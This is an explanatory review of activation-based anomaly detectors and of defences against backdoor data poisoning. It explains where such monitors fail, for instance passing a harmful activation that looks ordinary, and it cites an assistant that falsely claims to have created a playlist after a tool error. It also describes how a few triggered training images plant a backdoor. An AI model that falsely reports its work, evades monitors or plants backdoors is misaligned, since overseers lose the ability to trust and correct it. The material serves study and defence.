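# Do activation-based anomaly detectors find malfunction or only rarity?

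## What do these detectors measure, and how is that different from failure?

An activation-based anomaly detector reads a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, and flags inputs for which those numbers are unusual. Researchers have built such detectors for image classifiers and language models. Some score an input by its distance from the average case or by how densely other examples cluster around it, while others search a training set for a group of examples that does not belong. They need examples of ordinary operation but none of the fault, so they appeal to developers who worry about faults nobody has seen yet. However, unusual activations may come from either a broken computation or a harmless but rare kind of input.

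### From an input to a flag

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer computes for one input is an *activation*. A layer with three units might give (0.2, 1.5, 0.0) for one photograph of a cat, (0.3, 1.4, 0.1) for another, and (2.1, 0.0, 0.9) for a photograph of a lorry. In a large language model, the list has thousands of numbers. Each list is a point in a space, and inputs that the network processes similarly tend to have points close together.

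To fit a detector, an engineer runs examples through the network, records the activations and summarises their distribution. These examples, called the *reference data*, define what the detector counts as usual. If somebody has checked them and accepted them as normal behaviour, they form a *trusted set*. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, consider a defender who receives a finished model, knows nothing about its training, and has only a small trusted set to define normality. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fits detectors to the distribution of a model's activations on prompts from a trusted dataset.

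The fitted detector gives each new activation a score, higher for more unusual activations, and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of safe conversations from a familiar source exceed it. The test set had 2,160 such conversations, so about 22 of them are flagged because of how the threshold was set. A detector set this way flags 1 per cent of familiar, safe conversations even if the model never makes a mistake.

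In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define an anomaly as any point x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal behaviour and τ is a cut-off. They allow that a user might sometimes specify what is normal, as a legal code does, but in most applications nobody knows p⁺ and engineers have to estimate it from samples. Frequency in the sample then stands in for normality. Judgements about good and bad conduct can still enter through the choice of reference data or the training of the network, but the detector itself measures only where a point lies relative to the reference data.

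How far a sample lies from the rest depends on how distance is measured. For example, two images with similar pixels can produce very different activations in a network. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace the field's interest back to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that seem to "deviate markedly" from the rest. They point out that somebody has to decide how to measure deviation and how much counts as marked.

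### Measuring a detector

An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the reference data and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Suppose the activation is a single number, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 over the reference data. If the numbers follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of new in-distribution inputs will give a value between 6 and 14. But an in-distribution input may still give 15 and an OOD input may give 11, so the score is fallible evidence about an input's source.

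Suppose a detector flags 10 of 1,000 acceptable conversations and 20 of 50 failures. Its *false positive rate*, the share of acceptable cases flagged, is 1 per cent. Its *recall*, the share of failures flagged, is 40 per cent. Accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 95 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warn against relying on accuracy when one class far outnumbers the other. When failures are rarer, a smaller share of flags are correct. With 5 failures in 100,000 conversations, the same two rates would yield about 1,000 false alarms and 2 correct flags.

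A third measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so scoring cases at random gives an expected AUROC of 0.5. If three failures score 9, 6 and 4 and two acceptable cases score 5 and 3, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

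This arithmetic doesn't determine what counts as a "positive" case. Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished two tasks: detecting inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and detecting inputs from another source. Their score was the probability a network assigns to its top answer, which is an output rather than an internal activation, but the distinction also applies to activation-based detectors. For a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the score separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but it separated weblog text from newspaper text with an AUROC of only 0.61.

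The choice of which images count as in-distribution can reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared that confidence score with a rival method, GradNorm, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When every validation photograph counted as in-distribution, the confidence score did 27.54 per cent worse than GradNorm, judged by false positives at 95 per cent recall. When only the photographs that the classifier had got right counted, it did 16.55 per cent better. The usual test therefore penalises a detector for flagging a familiar image that the classifier got wrong, although a user who cares about errors would want that image flagged.

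Some experiments try to hold novelty fixed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to answer wrongly when the name Bob appears in the prompt and correctly when the name Alice does. It then fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions and measured its AUROC for distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Both sets of hard questions are new to the detector, so difficulty alone cannot produce a high AUROC. But the name Bob is also missing from the reference data, so rarity and failure still partly coincide.

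### Four things called an anomaly

Ruff and colleagues list words that people use more or less interchangeably with "anomalous", including rare, erroneous, faulty and malicious. They also mention cancer patients who survive for a very long time, who are rare but not faulty. For a neural network, at least four different things are called anomalous.

One is an unfamiliar input, such as a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*).

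An unusual input need not produce an unusual activation, because the network can represent different inputs similarly. Feng and colleagues suggest that internal representations lose distinctions that did not matter in training, which would let an unfamiliar conversation produce an ordinary activation. An ordinary input can also produce an unusual activation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, notes in its essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier.

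A model can also produce a wrong or harmful output on an input it was meant to handle. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign well within the conditions the car was designed for, which the model never learned because the engineers had tuned its training for the best overall score. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's *scope* as the set of inputs on which its answer matches the true one, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}. By this definition, a perfect monitor flags everything outside that set and nothing within it. Two networks trained for the same task will usually have different scopes, so even a complete description of the inputs is not enough on its own to determine which ones a monitor should flag.

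The last case is an acceptable output reached in an unintended way. In ARC's example, a model predicts what cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay in place or because a thief will tamper with the cameras, and the picture is the same either way. Keenan and colleagues give a similar example for image classifiers. A network may output "airplane" because it has detected the features of an airplane, or because someone has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour switched on by a trigger such as a small checkerboard pattern. If the picture does show an airplane, the label is correct in both cases, so checking it won't reveal the backdoor. A network that used the backdoor has failed a standard for how it should reach its answer, and someone has to supply that standard, usually through the trusted set.

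An activation-based detector measures only how unusual an activation is. How useful it is for detecting the other three depends on how strongly they correlate with unusual activations.

### Rare or typical, working or failing

The tests by Feng and colleagues include an example of every combination. They trained a *guard model*, a classifier that rates conversations as safe or unsafe. Their monitor adds the guard's rating to a weighted score for how far the conversation's activation is from those of safe training conversations. The percentages below show what share of each test set the monitor flagged when the guard was built on the 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 2.

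| | Working | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | A harmless chat, such as a knock-knock joke, machine-translated into Swahili (98.4%) | A model goes along with a harmful request that the user has disguised in a letter-substitution cipher (64.7% of the jailbreak set) |
| **Typical** | An everyday English question with a safe answer (1%, by choice of threshold) | A tool returns an error, and the assistant announces that it has created the user's "Gym Beats" playlist (2.7% of the set on missing or failed tools) |

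A monitor that tracked failure would have high numbers in the right-hand column and low ones in the left. But the highest number is for the harmless Swahili chats, none of which the guard model flagged on its own. The distance score helped with jailbreaks, of which the guard alone flagged 46.3 per cent. It helped very little with false reports like the one about the playlist, of which the guard alone flagged 0.6 per cent.

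The conversations in the bottom right cell are "typical" only in the sense that their scores mostly stayed under the threshold. Feng and colleagues classify that test set as out-of-distribution because they kept this sort of deception out of the training data. Since the monitor adds two scores, a confident "safe" from the guard can hide a raised distance. When they plotted the activations of a larger guard model from another family, the tool-call conversations lay well off the line formed by the familiar ones. Whether a failure looks ordinary therefore depends on the network, the detector and the threshold.

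### Two accounts of malfunction

Philosophers have debated the same distinction between rarity and malfunction in disease and broken artefacts. On a *statistical* account, a thing is defective because it is atypical of its kind. Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory of disease is related, but it applies the statistics to how well a part performs its function.

On a *teleological* account, a thing is defective because it fails to serve its purpose, whether a designer, a user or natural selection set that purpose. By this standard, if every smoke alarm in a batch stays silent in a fire, they are all defective, even though each is typical of the batch.

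Some engineers explicitly treat the safety of language models as a matter of typicality. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns the distribution of acceptable prompts and treats any significant departure from it as a potential threat. The system applies the same principle as activation-based detectors, but it scores text embeddings, which separate encoder networks compute from the prompt, instead of the guarded model's own activations. On OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive language, it wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe prompts at the threshold that caught 95 per cent of the harmful ones, against 75.2 per cent for the best competing method.

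That is a large gap, but part of it may have little to do with harm. The safe test prompts came from the same pool as the reference data and the harmful ones came from other datasets, so a detector that only recognised prompts from a different source would also do well. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75 per cent fewer needless refusals than traditional methods on the OR-Bench benchmark, which is harder to explain by a difference in source. A teleologist can accept all these figures, because they would show that harmful prompts are often atypical without settling whether being atypical is what makes a prompt harmful.

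### Who uses them, and for what

How much the difference matters depends on what people do with the examples a detector flags. Developers can use a detector to screen training data. The work on "quirky" language models proposes using a model's internal features to find anomalous training signals, so that supervisors can investigate or discard them. Discarding examples only because they are rare may remove the ones the model most needs to learn from.

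Other papers propose that the system decline to answer when an input is flagged. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a cooking recipe; the system could then tell the user that it cannot produce an output. Here rarity is a fair reason to stop even if the summary would have been fine, because nobody has tested the model on recipes. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a score above the threshold makes the system abstain and return a safe fallback reply. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it blocks by mistake, leaving users without something they reasonably asked for.

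Developers can also leave the model running and monitor it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the system might block a flagged response or send the conversation to the developer for review. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises the possibility of flagging an action that a model takes for abnormal reasons, even when nobody can yet describe those reasons. Hodge and colleagues include detectors among the run-time monitors of autonomous vehicles and robots, where an alert means the machine may have left the conditions for which its makers argued it was safe.

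*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) draws on guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency that separates monitoring the input, the output and the system's internal representation of the situation. To monitor the internal representation, it proposes discarding a prediction when the representation lacks the features the landing model has been shown to rely on. This tests whether the model has what it needs to do its job, so an input could pass or fail regardless of how often similar inputs had appeared before.

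## How do distance and density detectors score an activation?

A detector can score an activation by its distance from the centre of the reference data, but ordinary distance misleads when activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose one unit's output usually lies between 0 and 50 and another's between 0.9 and 1.1. A shift of 2 is small for the first unit but far outside the second's usual range. The *Mahalanobis distance* accounts for this by measuring the shift along each direction in standard deviations of the reference data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied it to image classifiers, and later researchers have modified that detector in many ways.

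### From class means to a score

Lee and colleagues started with a trained classifier. Its last step, the *softmax*, turns the final activation into a probability for each class. Those probabilities can be high even for an image unlike anything in the training set, so the team scored the activation itself. They assumed that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and that every class has the same spread around its own centre. If so, the correct class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. The team took this as a sign that a softmax classifier's activations might be distributed this way, but it is weak evidence because other distributions lead to the same form.

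To fit the detector, an engineer averages the training activations in each class c, which gives a class mean μ_c. The next step is to subtract from every training activation the mean of its own class and compute the covariance matrix Σ of the differences. This matrix, which all the classes share, records how much each unit varies and how strongly each pair of units varies together. For a new activation z, the squared distance to class c is

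d_c²(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ divides the squared shift along each direction by the variance in that direction. The detector's score is the smallest of the squared distances to the class means. A photograph of a cat therefore scores low if its activation is near the cat mean, however far it is from the lorry mean. Lee and colleagues also used these distances to classify images by choosing the nearest class, which was about as accurate as the softmax.

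They then made two additions. The first changes every pixel of the new image slightly, in whichever direction brings its activation closer to the nearest class, and scores the altered image. This helps because the distance usually shrinks faster for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The second repeats the whole procedure at several layers and takes a weighted sum of the scores.

The table gives their results for a ResNet, a common type of image network. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. The outliers were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The last column gives the share of house numbers that each score flagged when it also flagged 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

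| Score | AUROC | House numbers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 | 32.5% |
| Distance at the final layer | 0.939 | 54.5% |
| Distance, with altered pixels | 0.983 | 92.3% |
| Distance, with several layers | 0.984 | 91.5% |
| Distance, with both additions | 0.991 | 96.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the additions, both of which relied on example outliers. Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights by training a logistic regression to separate familiar images from outliers. They also tuned the size of the pixel change, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from the house-number dataset used in the test. The weighted sum therefore also reflects which layers separate photographs from house numbers.

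Developers rarely have examples of the outliers they will meet, so Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector on adversarial images, which are familiar photographs with small changes designed to fool the classifier. With this tuning, the share of house numbers caught fell only from 90.8 to 89.6 per cent for one network trained on CIFAR-10, but from 91.9 to 41.9 per cent for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

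Layer weights that suit one kind of outlier can be wrong for another, so an engineer who picks the layers also picks which kinds of rarity the detector responds to. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, added either a grey square or a white ring to chest X-rays and measured the distance at every stage of the network. The two marks were easiest to detect at different depths, and the best layer weights for one made detection of the other worse. They also trained networks on scans without medical devices and tested them on scans with pacemakers. The AUROC was 0.571 at the last hidden layer, where researchers commonly measure the distance, and 0.751 at the best layer, but finding the best layer required the test results.

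### Distance and density in a single Gaussian

Lee and colleagues remark that their score corresponds to the logarithm of a probability density. For one Gaussian in D dimensions the link is exact:

log p(z) = −½ d²(z) − ½ log |Σ| − (D/2) log 2π

The last two terms are the same for every activation, so the density falls as the distance rises. Flagging every activation beyond a certain distance is therefore the same as flagging every activation below a certain density. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly by this rule, p⁺(x) ≤ τ, and here the estimate of p⁺ is a Gaussian.

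With several classes, distance and density can rank activations differently. If the classes share a covariance matrix, the distance to the nearest class ranks activations by the highest class density, whereas the overall density adds the class densities together. If each class has its own matrix, as in the version Anthony and Kamnitsas used, |Σ| differs between classes, so a tightly packed class has a higher density than a spread-out one at the same distance.

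A small example shows how this criterion can miss a fault. Take a layer with two units whose reference activations follow a Gaussian centred on (0, 0). The first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 0.04, and the two are uncorrelated, so

d² = x²/4 + y²/0.04

In two dimensions, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and it exceeds 9.21 for 1 per cent of reference activations. An engineer who accepts a false positive rate of 1 per cent would set the threshold there. Suppose that a later layer uses only the first coordinate and malfunctions whenever that coordinate exceeds 2.5.

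| Activation | d² | Reference data at least this far out | Flagged? | Does the later layer act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 32% | No | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 25 | 0.0004% | Yes | No |

The detector passes the harmful activation, (3, 0), because it is ordinary, and flags the inert one, (0, 1), because it is rare. Both results are statistically correct. The formula doesn't include the later layer, so repairing the fault would not change either score.

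About 10.6 per cent of activations drawn from this Gaussian would trigger the fault, and the detector would flag fewer than 4 per cent of those. Anyone who checked the reference data would probably have noticed such a common fault. The example therefore makes most sense if nobody checked the data, or if somebody changed the later layer after the engineer recorded the data.

Whether the detector catches a fault also depends on which direction triggers it. If the later layer instead malfunctioned whenever the second coordinate exceeded 0.7, d² would be above 12.25 in every such case and the detector would catch them all.

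### Where the distance gets its power

The inert activation scored high because it had moved along a direction of low variance that the later layer ignored. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found something similar in a real classifier. They doubted the detector's assumption that all classes have the same spread, because each class's final activations in a softmax classifier tend to extend from the origin in a different direction. They asked why the detector still worked so well.

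They split the distance into *principal components*, perpendicular directions ranked by how much the reference data vary along them:

d² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_D²/λ_D

Here y_i is the shift along component i and λ_i is the variance along it. Because each term is divided by λ_i, a tiny shift along a low-variance component can add as much to the total as a large shift along a high-variance one. Writing the distance as a sum also made it possible to compute it from only some of the components.

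The final activation of their ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, had 512 components, and the first nine accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance. A logistic regression that used only those nine classified 94.1 per cent of images correctly, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, its accuracy was 20.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. But those 503 low-variance components were better for detecting images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.881 for the first nine and 0.939 for the distance over all 512.

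On this test, then, the distance got its detection power from directions that carry little information about the class. The experiment does not quite show that the classifier does not use them, because Kamoi and Kobayashi trained new classifiers on parts of the activation without switching off those directions inside the original network, and 20.5 per cent is still twice the chance rate. They also subtracted the class means before choosing components for the detector but not for the classifiers, so the two sets of components differed slightly. This mismatch probably matters little, because when they ignored the classes and measured distance from a single overall mean, the two sets matched and the low-variance components again gave 0.939.

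Images of house numbers thus produced shifts that were rare in the reference data but had little to do with how the network tells a cat from a lorry. If so, the distance should complement a score based on the classifier's confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by combining their class-free distance with ODIN, a refined version of the softmax score. After tuning on house numbers, they tested the ResNet on photographs from a third dataset, TinyImageNet. The distance alone gave an AUROC of 0.894, ODIN alone gave 0.829, and the combination gave 0.964. Combining the two usually helped, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 it gave an AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.851 for the distance alone.

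Class information mattered more for some adversarial images. On one type of attack against the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the original distance reached 0.853, compared with 0.735 for the class-free version.

### Subtracting what the classes share

The low-variance directions were much less useful for detecting outliers that resemble the reference data, which researchers call *near* OOD, than for detecting house numbers, which look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Both datasets contain small photographs of everyday things, but the classes differ. The outliers differed from familiar images mainly in the 120 components with the highest variance. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.750, while the class-free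 distance, which had matched it on house numbers, had an AUROC of 0.529, close to chance.

Ren and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions. Two familiar classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the outliers were centred on −3 and 3. In the other 1,023 dimensions, familiar points and outliers had the same distribution. An average outlier is eight standard deviations from the nearest class's mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the other dimensions add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation partly hides the gap of 64, so the AUROC was only 0.831, even though the first dimension alone separated the two groups cleanly.

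Their remedy, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, subtracts a second distance:

RMD_c(z) = d_c²(z) − d₀²(z)

Here d₀² is the squared distance from the centre of one Gaussian fitted to all the reference data, regardless of class. Dimensions in which the classes do not differ add about the same amount to both terms and cancel out. The new score raised the AUROC to 1 in the simulation, and from 0.750 to 0.811 with CIFAR-100 as the reference data. It is equivalent to comparing two densities, so an activation counts as unusual if it fits the reference data as a whole better than it fits any one class.

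Because of the subtraction, the relative distance can be low even for an extremely rare activation. For example, if an activation lies ten standard deviations out along a direction that all the classes share, that adds 100 to both terms and leaves their difference unchanged.

The plain distance can also become worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the classifier improves. In an experiment on bacterial DNA by Ren and colleagues, a network's test accuracy rose from 82.2 to 85.7 per cent during training, while the plain distance's AUROC for detecting sequences from unfamiliar bacteria fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative distance's AUROC improved with training and ended at 0.690.

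Changing the network can affect detection more than changing the formula. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used the plain distance to tell CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, with networks first trained on a much larger image dataset. A Vision Transformer, which uses the kind of architecture common in language models, gave an AUROC of 0.955. A large ResNet gave 0.901, although it classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately (91.6 against 91.0 per cent). When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a Vision Transformer, the relative distance gave a slightly lower AUROC than the plain distance (0.931 against 0.944). They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the directions the classes share, which would leave little for the relative distance to subtract.

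*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance still detects near outliers, which resemble the reference data, poorly. On a standard benchmark its average AUROC was 0.688, and adjusting the covariance matrix raised it to 0.798. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the relative Mahalanobis distance relies on assumptions that often fail on varied data, and that it becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate. The covariance matrix for a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer reference examples than units, the estimated variance in some directions is zero and the matrix has no inverse.

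### Neighbours, mixtures and flows

Other detectors do not assume that the reference activations follow a single Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scores a new activation by its distance to the k-th nearest reference activation. The choice of k determines how many similar reference examples an activation needs to score as normal. If k is 50 and the reference data include a remote cluster of 20 faulty examples, a new activation in that cluster still scores high, because its fiftieth neighbour lies outside it. If the cluster held 60 faulty examples, the same activation would score low.

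This method first scales every activation to length 1, so the score depends only on the activation's direction. Like the Mahalanobis detectors, it can work only if the outliers are far from the reference data. Salehi and colleagues list this as an assumption of distance-based methods in general.

A nearest-neighbour score applies one threshold everywhere, which works badly when some kinds of input are more varied than others. Suppose the activations in one cluster are about 0.1 apart and those in another are about 2 apart. A new activation at a distance of 1 from the tight cluster is unusual for that cluster, but any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag the whole loose cluster. The *local outlier factor* instead divides the density around an activation's neighbours by the density around the activation itself. The unusual activation would score about 10 and members of the loose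 cluster about 1. The score is high only when an activation is more isolated than its neighbours, so a rare and varied kind of input can go unflagged if the reference data include enough of it.

A *Gaussian mixture* models the reference data as several overlapping Gaussians and flags activations that have a low density under the whole mixture. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) describes Lee and colleagues' model as a mixture with one Gaussian per class. Its own version treats the units as uncorrelated, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate but means the model cannot detect an unusual combination of usual values. For example, if two units always rise and fall together, an activation with one high and the other low breaks the pattern, even though each value is normal on its own. *IGEOOD* pairs this model with a different distance measure, which can also use the spread of the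 outliers if some examples are available.

The most flexible of these density models is the *normalising flow*, a network that learns a reversible map f from the data to a space where they follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of z is then

log p(z) = log p_G(f(z)) + log |det ∂f/∂z|

where p_G is the density of the simple distribution and the second term corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes the space around z. In principle, a flow can fit clusters of any shape. Ren and colleagues fitted a small one to the activations of their CIFAR-100 network, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images was 0.761, hardly better than the 0.749 of the plain Mahalanobis distance in the same comparison. The relative version of the flow score reached 0.783, below the 0.810 of the relative Mahalanobis distance. A deeper flow might have done better, but the crude shape of the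 Gaussian was evidently not the main problem.

### Why density is a poor guide even to rarity

In high dimensions, a low density does not always mean that an activation is rare, and the densest point can lie where activations almost never occur. If the reference activations follow a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, their squared distances from the mean average 100, and fewer than one activation in 100,000 has a squared distance below 50. Yet the density is highest at the mean itself. This is possible because density is probability per unit of volume, and a high-dimensional space has hardly any volume near the centre. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) state the general result in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, which is that most of a standard Gaussian's probability in D dimensions lies close to a sphere of radius √D.

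A Mahalanobis detector flags an activation only when its distance from the mean exceeds a threshold, so the mean itself counts as the most normal activation. If a broken layer returned the mean activation for every input, the network would be useless, but every input would get the best possible score.

The same thing can happen to an entire dataset. If foreign activations have the same mean as the reference data but half the standard deviation in each of the 100 dimensions, their squared distances average 25, and the detector rates them as more normal than the reference data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found this kind of reversal in models that estimate the density of images (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). They trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per dimension it needed to encode new images, where fewer bits mean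 a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images took 3.46 bits per dimension on average, and images of house numbers took 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image, even though the model had never seen that dataset.

Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other families of image model, and in flows trained on clothing, celebrity faces and ImageNet photographs. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood. The correction term for stretching and squeezing had at first seemed responsible for the pattern, but CIFAR-10 flows in which that term is constant also gave house numbers the higher likelihood. For those flows, the means and variances of the two datasets, together with the curvature of the model's density, could explain the gap. The results show that a flexible model with plenty of data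 can still give a foreign dataset a higher likelihood than its own, but not how often this happens with activations, since these models worked on pixels.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes testing whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual values for familiar data, which flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. The paper reports that the test detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases. For the 100-dimensional Gaussian, a similar rule would flag squared distances below about 67 or above about 140, and it would catch the broken layer. It would still miss the harmful activation in the two-dimensional example, because that activation's squared distance of 2.25 is close to the average of 2.

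Density also depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose a unit's output x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that high values are denser than low ones. Recording x⁴ instead loses no information, since x can be recovered from it. But it squeezes the low values together and spreads out the high ones, and the density becomes 1/(2x²). At x = 0.2 the density rises from 0.4 to 12.5, and at x = 0.9 it falls from 1.8 to about 0.6. The change of scale alone makes the activation that looked rarer look more common.

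Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any continuous density that is positive everywhere, a reversible recoding can give each point almost any density. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, some recoding will swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier. Typicality tests fail in the same way because they also rely on density. Better density estimates would not help, since the proofs assume that the true density is known.

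Their argument rests on the principle that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how it is encoded. This applies to activations even though the rest of the network uses their particular encoding, because an engineer could recode a layer's output and rebuild the next layer to undo the change. The network would then give the same answer to every input, but a density detector at that layer might flag different inputs. A recoding that only rotates, shifts or rescales the activations would not change how the detector ranks inputs, because it changes every density by the same factor. The steps between a network's layers are not usually that simple, so moving a detector from one layer to the next can change the ranking.

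Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely recode data to mislead a detector, and their proofs do not predict how often a detector will fail in ordinary use. They recommend stating the assumptions, for example by scoring each input with the ratio of two densities, one for normal data and one for a background. Recoding changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a ratio of this kind, but it uses fitted Gaussians instead of the true densities, so recoding may change the score. Choosing the background also requires guessing in advance what the anomalies will be like.

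## How do spectral signatures and activation clustering pick out poisoned examples?

A distance or density detector defines normal by its reference data, so it can miss a fault that is already common in those data. Spectral signatures and activation clustering address this problem. Engineers use them to search each class of an unchecked training set for a group of examples that the network processes differently from the rest.

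### Planting a backdoor

In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with some of the examples a network will learn from. This is a risk because developers often collect training data from crowdworkers, customers or the web. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) poisoned a road-sign classifier by adding a picture of a Post-it note to photographs of stop signs and labelling them as speed-limit signs.

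A network trained on these photographs learns to classify a stop sign with a note on it as a speed limit sign. It still learns to recognise ordinary stop signs, because those keep the right label, so its accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changes. Testing will therefore not reveal the backdoor unless someone happens to try the trigger. The attacker can later activate the backdoor by sticking a note on a real stop sign.

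The attack needs few poisoned examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each class. They added a small mark, such as a coloured pixel or an X, to 250 images of one class and labelled them as another class. In some of their attacks, the trained network gave the attacker's label to more than 99 per cent of marked test images.

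### The direction of greatest variance

After such an attack, the target class contains a large group of genuine examples and a small group of poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues look for the second group as follows. They train a network on the suspect data and record the activation r_i of every example in a class at a late layer. They subtract the mean activation of the class, r̄, and find the direction v along which the centred activations vary most. This direction is the *top singular vector* of the matrix of centred activations, and also their first principal component. Each example's score is its squared shift along that direction:

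τ_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

The spectral signature score uses only the direction where the variance is highest, whereas the Mahalanobis distance divides out the variance along each direction. The engineer then estimates the largest number of poisoned examples a class might contain, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each class, and retrains the network from scratch.

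The method works if the poison creates the direction of greatest variance. Tran and colleagues expect it to, because the trigger alone is enough to determine the label, so training strengthens the trigger's signal. When they added marked cars to the cat class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same procedure failed on raw pixels, where ordinary variation among the images obscured the mark.

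They also prove a condition under which the score is reliable. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. Let μ_D and μ_W be the mean activations of the clean and poisoned groups, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The score separates the groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Some cut-off then catches all but a share ε of the poisoned examples and flags less than a share ε of the clean ones. With 5 per cent poison, the condition requires the means to be about 11 standard deviations apart. It is sufficient but not necessary, and it is strict because the proof covers distributions of almost any shape.

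In their main results, Tran and colleagues report eight attacks with 250 poisoned images each. The method removed all the poisoned images in four attacks and left 7 to 57 in each of the others. After retraining, the network gave marked images the attacker's label at most 0.8 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data did. The four attacks with poison left over had also been the least successful. They had fooled the original network on 74 to 90 per cent of marked images, while the other four had fooled it on at least 97.9 per cent. A backdoor the network learned less thoroughly probably leaves a weaker signal in its activations.

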